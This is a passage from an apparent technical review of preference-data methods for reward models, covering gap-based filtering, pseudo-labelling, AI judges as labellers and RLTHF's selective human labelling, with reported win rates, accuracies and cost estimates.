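### Keeping only the clear preferences

Some developers filter comparisons by how strongly a reward model prefers one answer. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, first trained a reward model on all their comparisons from Anthropic's data. They ranked the pairs by the absolute gap between the two scores, then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. As a control, they trained on random subsets of the same sizes.

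GPT-4 then compared each finished policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table gives the best win rate across the data sizes tried, with the share of data kept in brackets.

| Starting model and method | All data | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama, 3 billion, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
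| Mistral, 7 billion, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

The random column is the fairer comparison because both subset columns show the best of several runs. Filtering still beat random selection by 6 to 11 points, more than twice the sampling error on 512 prompts. Performance generally fell when the team kept less than about half of the data. The team suspects that the reward model then learned an oversimplified preference.

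The theory behind the filter is weaker than the results. Lin and colleagues calculate how much using a single label instead of the average of many distorts the loss. For a pair on which a share $p$ of people prefer the chosen answer, the distortion is $(1-p)\,d$, where $d$ is the reward gap. They then average the squares of the two factors separately, as if $p$ and $d$ were unrelated, and conclude that larger gaps are always better. But in a good reward model, $d$ equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The distortion is then zero for an exact tie, rises to a maximum at $p \approx 0.78$, and falls again, so it does not justify removing the closest pairs.

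A simpler explanation is that small-gap pairs have worse labels. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on fewer than half of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, and on 83% in the fifth with the largest. The reward models trained on filtered data were also more confident on held-out pairs, but no more accurate. With a fixed KL coefficient, larger score gaps act like a weaker KL penalty, so part of the improvement may come from stronger optimisation, which a developer could get by lowering $\beta$.

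The filter saved no labelling, because the first reward model had already trained on the whole set. A developer could train that model on a first batch of labels and then pay for more labels only on large-gap pairs. This would resemble the selection rules that worked well for DPO in the previous section, and it would share their drawback that each label adds little the model couldn't already predict.

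### Labels from the reward model itself

Unlabelled pairs cost almost nothing, because a language model can write as many answers as a developer wants. Pseudo-labelling labels these pairs with the reward model's own predictions. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* describes a 2024 method that trains a reward model on the human-labelled pairs, uses it to predict labels for the other pairs, keeps the predictions above a confidence threshold, retrains on the human and predicted labels together, and repeats.

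The threshold is needed because training a model on its own predictions as soft labels would not change it, since the target would be the reward gap it already gives. Rounding a confident prediction up to 1 widens the gap in the direction the model already favoured. This can help if it makes the model apply a correct rule more consistently to new texts.

It can also entrench a wrong rule. Suppose the reward model is 95% confident that people prefer the much longer answer in a pair, when they do so only 70% of the time. All such pairs pass a 90% confidence threshold, and their new labels all favour the longer answer. Thirty per cent of those labels are wrong, and the next reward model becomes even more confident that people prefer longer answers.

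In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) started with labels from GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, and retrained a reward model for five rounds on the labels it agreed with most strongly. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% on Anthropic's conversations and from 74.7% to 75.2% on Reddit summaries. Adding human labels in each round raised it to 87.7% on the conversations and 83.7% on the summaries.

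Newer methods include safeguards against mistaken pseudo-labels. *PerSPL* (2026) replaces the pseudo-labels every round, restarts the reward model from random weights, and calibrates the model's confidence using only human labels. This makes a mistaken pseudo-label less likely to become permanent, but calibration can't correct errors on kinds of answers that no human label covers. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) applies pseudo-labels to single answers, marking each as good or bad according to a reward threshold. It proves that a suitable threshold exists once the model separates good answers from bad ones by a wide margin, but a developer has the least need for extra labels at that point.

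A small linear classifier can also supply the labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained one on a language model's hidden states using 500 human comparisons, then used it to label 50,000 pairs for DPO. On Anthropic's data, the classifier matched the human label 57 to 62% of the time. Policies trained on its labels beat those trained directly on the 500 comparisons at four of five model sizes.

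The real saving looks smaller than the hundredfold reduction in the paper's conclusion. With DPO on Anthropic's data, direct training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels to overtake the probe, so the probe made 500 labels worth about two to five times as many. Against direct training on 50,000 human labels, the probe lost 61 to 67% of comparisons. The probe's much better results with IPO are hard to trust because, on the two other datasets, IPO policies trained on completely random labels beat the probe's policies at every model size.

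### AI judges in place of people

Language models began supplying preference judgements early in the history of RLHF. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model criticise its own answers in 2022, and Lee and colleagues' RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) used language models as labellers in 2023. Melikidze and colleagues note that open models such as Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 have since learned from AI-labelled comparisons.

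AI labels cost much less than human ones. If a judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 tokens of reasoning, at assumed prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, its label costs about 0.9 cents, compared with $5.60 for the copywriter's. An AI judge also answers within seconds, so a developer can label the current policy's answers throughout training instead of waiting for a vendor's next delivery. This mostly solves the problem of ageing labels.

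Xu and colleagues used DPO to train policies on different labels for the same pairs. They then used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare the policies' answers with those of the supervised model on 4,000 prompts.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, Anthropic's conversations | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
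| People, after a reward model reversed the labels it disagreed with | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On summaries, the AI labels and the original human labels were equally good. On conversations, the human labels were slightly better, but cleaning them helped more than switching from GPT-4o's labels to human ones. These results make a strong case for replacing human labels with AI labels in an ordinary crowdsourced dataset.

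However, a language model also judged the outcome, so the test can overrate the AI-labelled policy if Claude and GPT-4o both like a style that people dislike. Xu and colleagues chose a judge from a different developer to reduce this risk, but the nine leading judges amounted to about two independent votes, which suggests that changing developers removes only part of it.

Other measurements suggest that AI judges agree with each other more than with people. Galatolo and Beloucif had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge pairs of responses from three datasets. It matched 89.9% of the labels in Nectar and 71.2% in UltraFeedback, which were both labelled by language models, but only 47.2% of Anthropic's human labels, no better than chance. Those human labels are very noisy, and GPT-4o matched 74.7% of them in a cleaned version, so a stronger judge and better labels can close much of the gap.

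AI judges may be least reliable for people whose tastes differ from those in standard training data. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset that records each labeller's cultural background. In a pretrained model, the average hidden states of preferred and rejected answers differed clearly. After standard preference training, the difference shrank or disappeared. The evidence is indirect because they compared hidden states, not verdicts, but it suggests that aligning a model to one group's preferences can make it worse at recognising another's.

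An AI judge can be wrong because it lacks knowledge, as when it misses a bug, or because its preferences differ from people's. Better models should make fewer mistakes of the first kind, but their preferences won't necessarily be closer to people's. A policy from the same model family as the judge may also start with the same preferences, so training would reinforce what the policy already does.

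Collecting more AI labels doesn't correct a consistent difference between AI and human judgements. Suppose people are evenly split between long and short answers of equal quality, but an AI judge picks the long one 60% of the time. A million AI labels would give a very precise estimate that is still 10 points too high. An estimate from 25 human labels has a typical sampling error of 10 points, and 400 labels reduce it to 2.5. For questions like this one, a few hundred human labels give a more accurate estimate than any number of AI labels.

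### Sending the hard pairs to people

If AI judges handle most pairs well, developers can save human effort for the rest. RLTHF, the system that Xu and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The system sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
3. Where the reward model disagrees strongly, the system reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs in the doubtful region next to these.
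4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with the strongest agreement. The process then returns to step 2.

The team ran this on a quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. Human labels for 6% of Anthropic's pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, human labels for 7% of pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. After DPO, the policies beat the supervised model in 58.1% of comparisons on Anthropic's data and 62.3% on summaries, higher than the win rates in any row of the table above. With the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs, the win rates were only 52.5% and 59.8%.

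At the copywriter's rate, labelling all 161,000 of Anthropic's pairs would cost about $900,000. Labelling 6% of them would cost about $54,000, and the AI labels would add roughly $1,500.

Choosing the right pairs explains only part of the gain. If GPT-4o mislabels a quarter of the pairs, three in four human labels placed at random will match its answer, so perfect targeting could correct at most four times as many errors as random placement. When Xu and colleagues kept the targeted human labels but stopped repeating them and stopped dropping doubtful AI labels, accuracy after five rounds was only about 76% on both datasets, because the uncorrected AI labels outweighed the human ones.

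The experiment was also easier than real labelling because no new people took part. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, after a reward model trained on them had reversed the 25% or 20% that did not match its predictions. The resulting labels were therefore preferences that a reward model can learn. Real labellers would be less predictable, especially on hard pairs. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time, so an accuracy of 89.6% against the original labels would have been impossible.

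Disagreement among AI judges can also be used to identify hard pairs. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) collected three AI votes on each pair of corrected sentences. Where people reached a consensus, unanimous AI labels matched it 77.4% of the time and split ones 57.9%. The check covered only 100 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance, and even unanimous labels were wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

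Like active learning, sending people the pairs that the reward model is unsure about misses its confident errors, such as a preference for lists learned from GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues' system does ask people about a few confident pairs at the start, but fewer than one in 1,000. A developer could add a random sample of confident pairs to every batch. Labelling 300 of them would cost roughly $1,700 and show how often the judge disagrees with people, to within about 5 percentage points.
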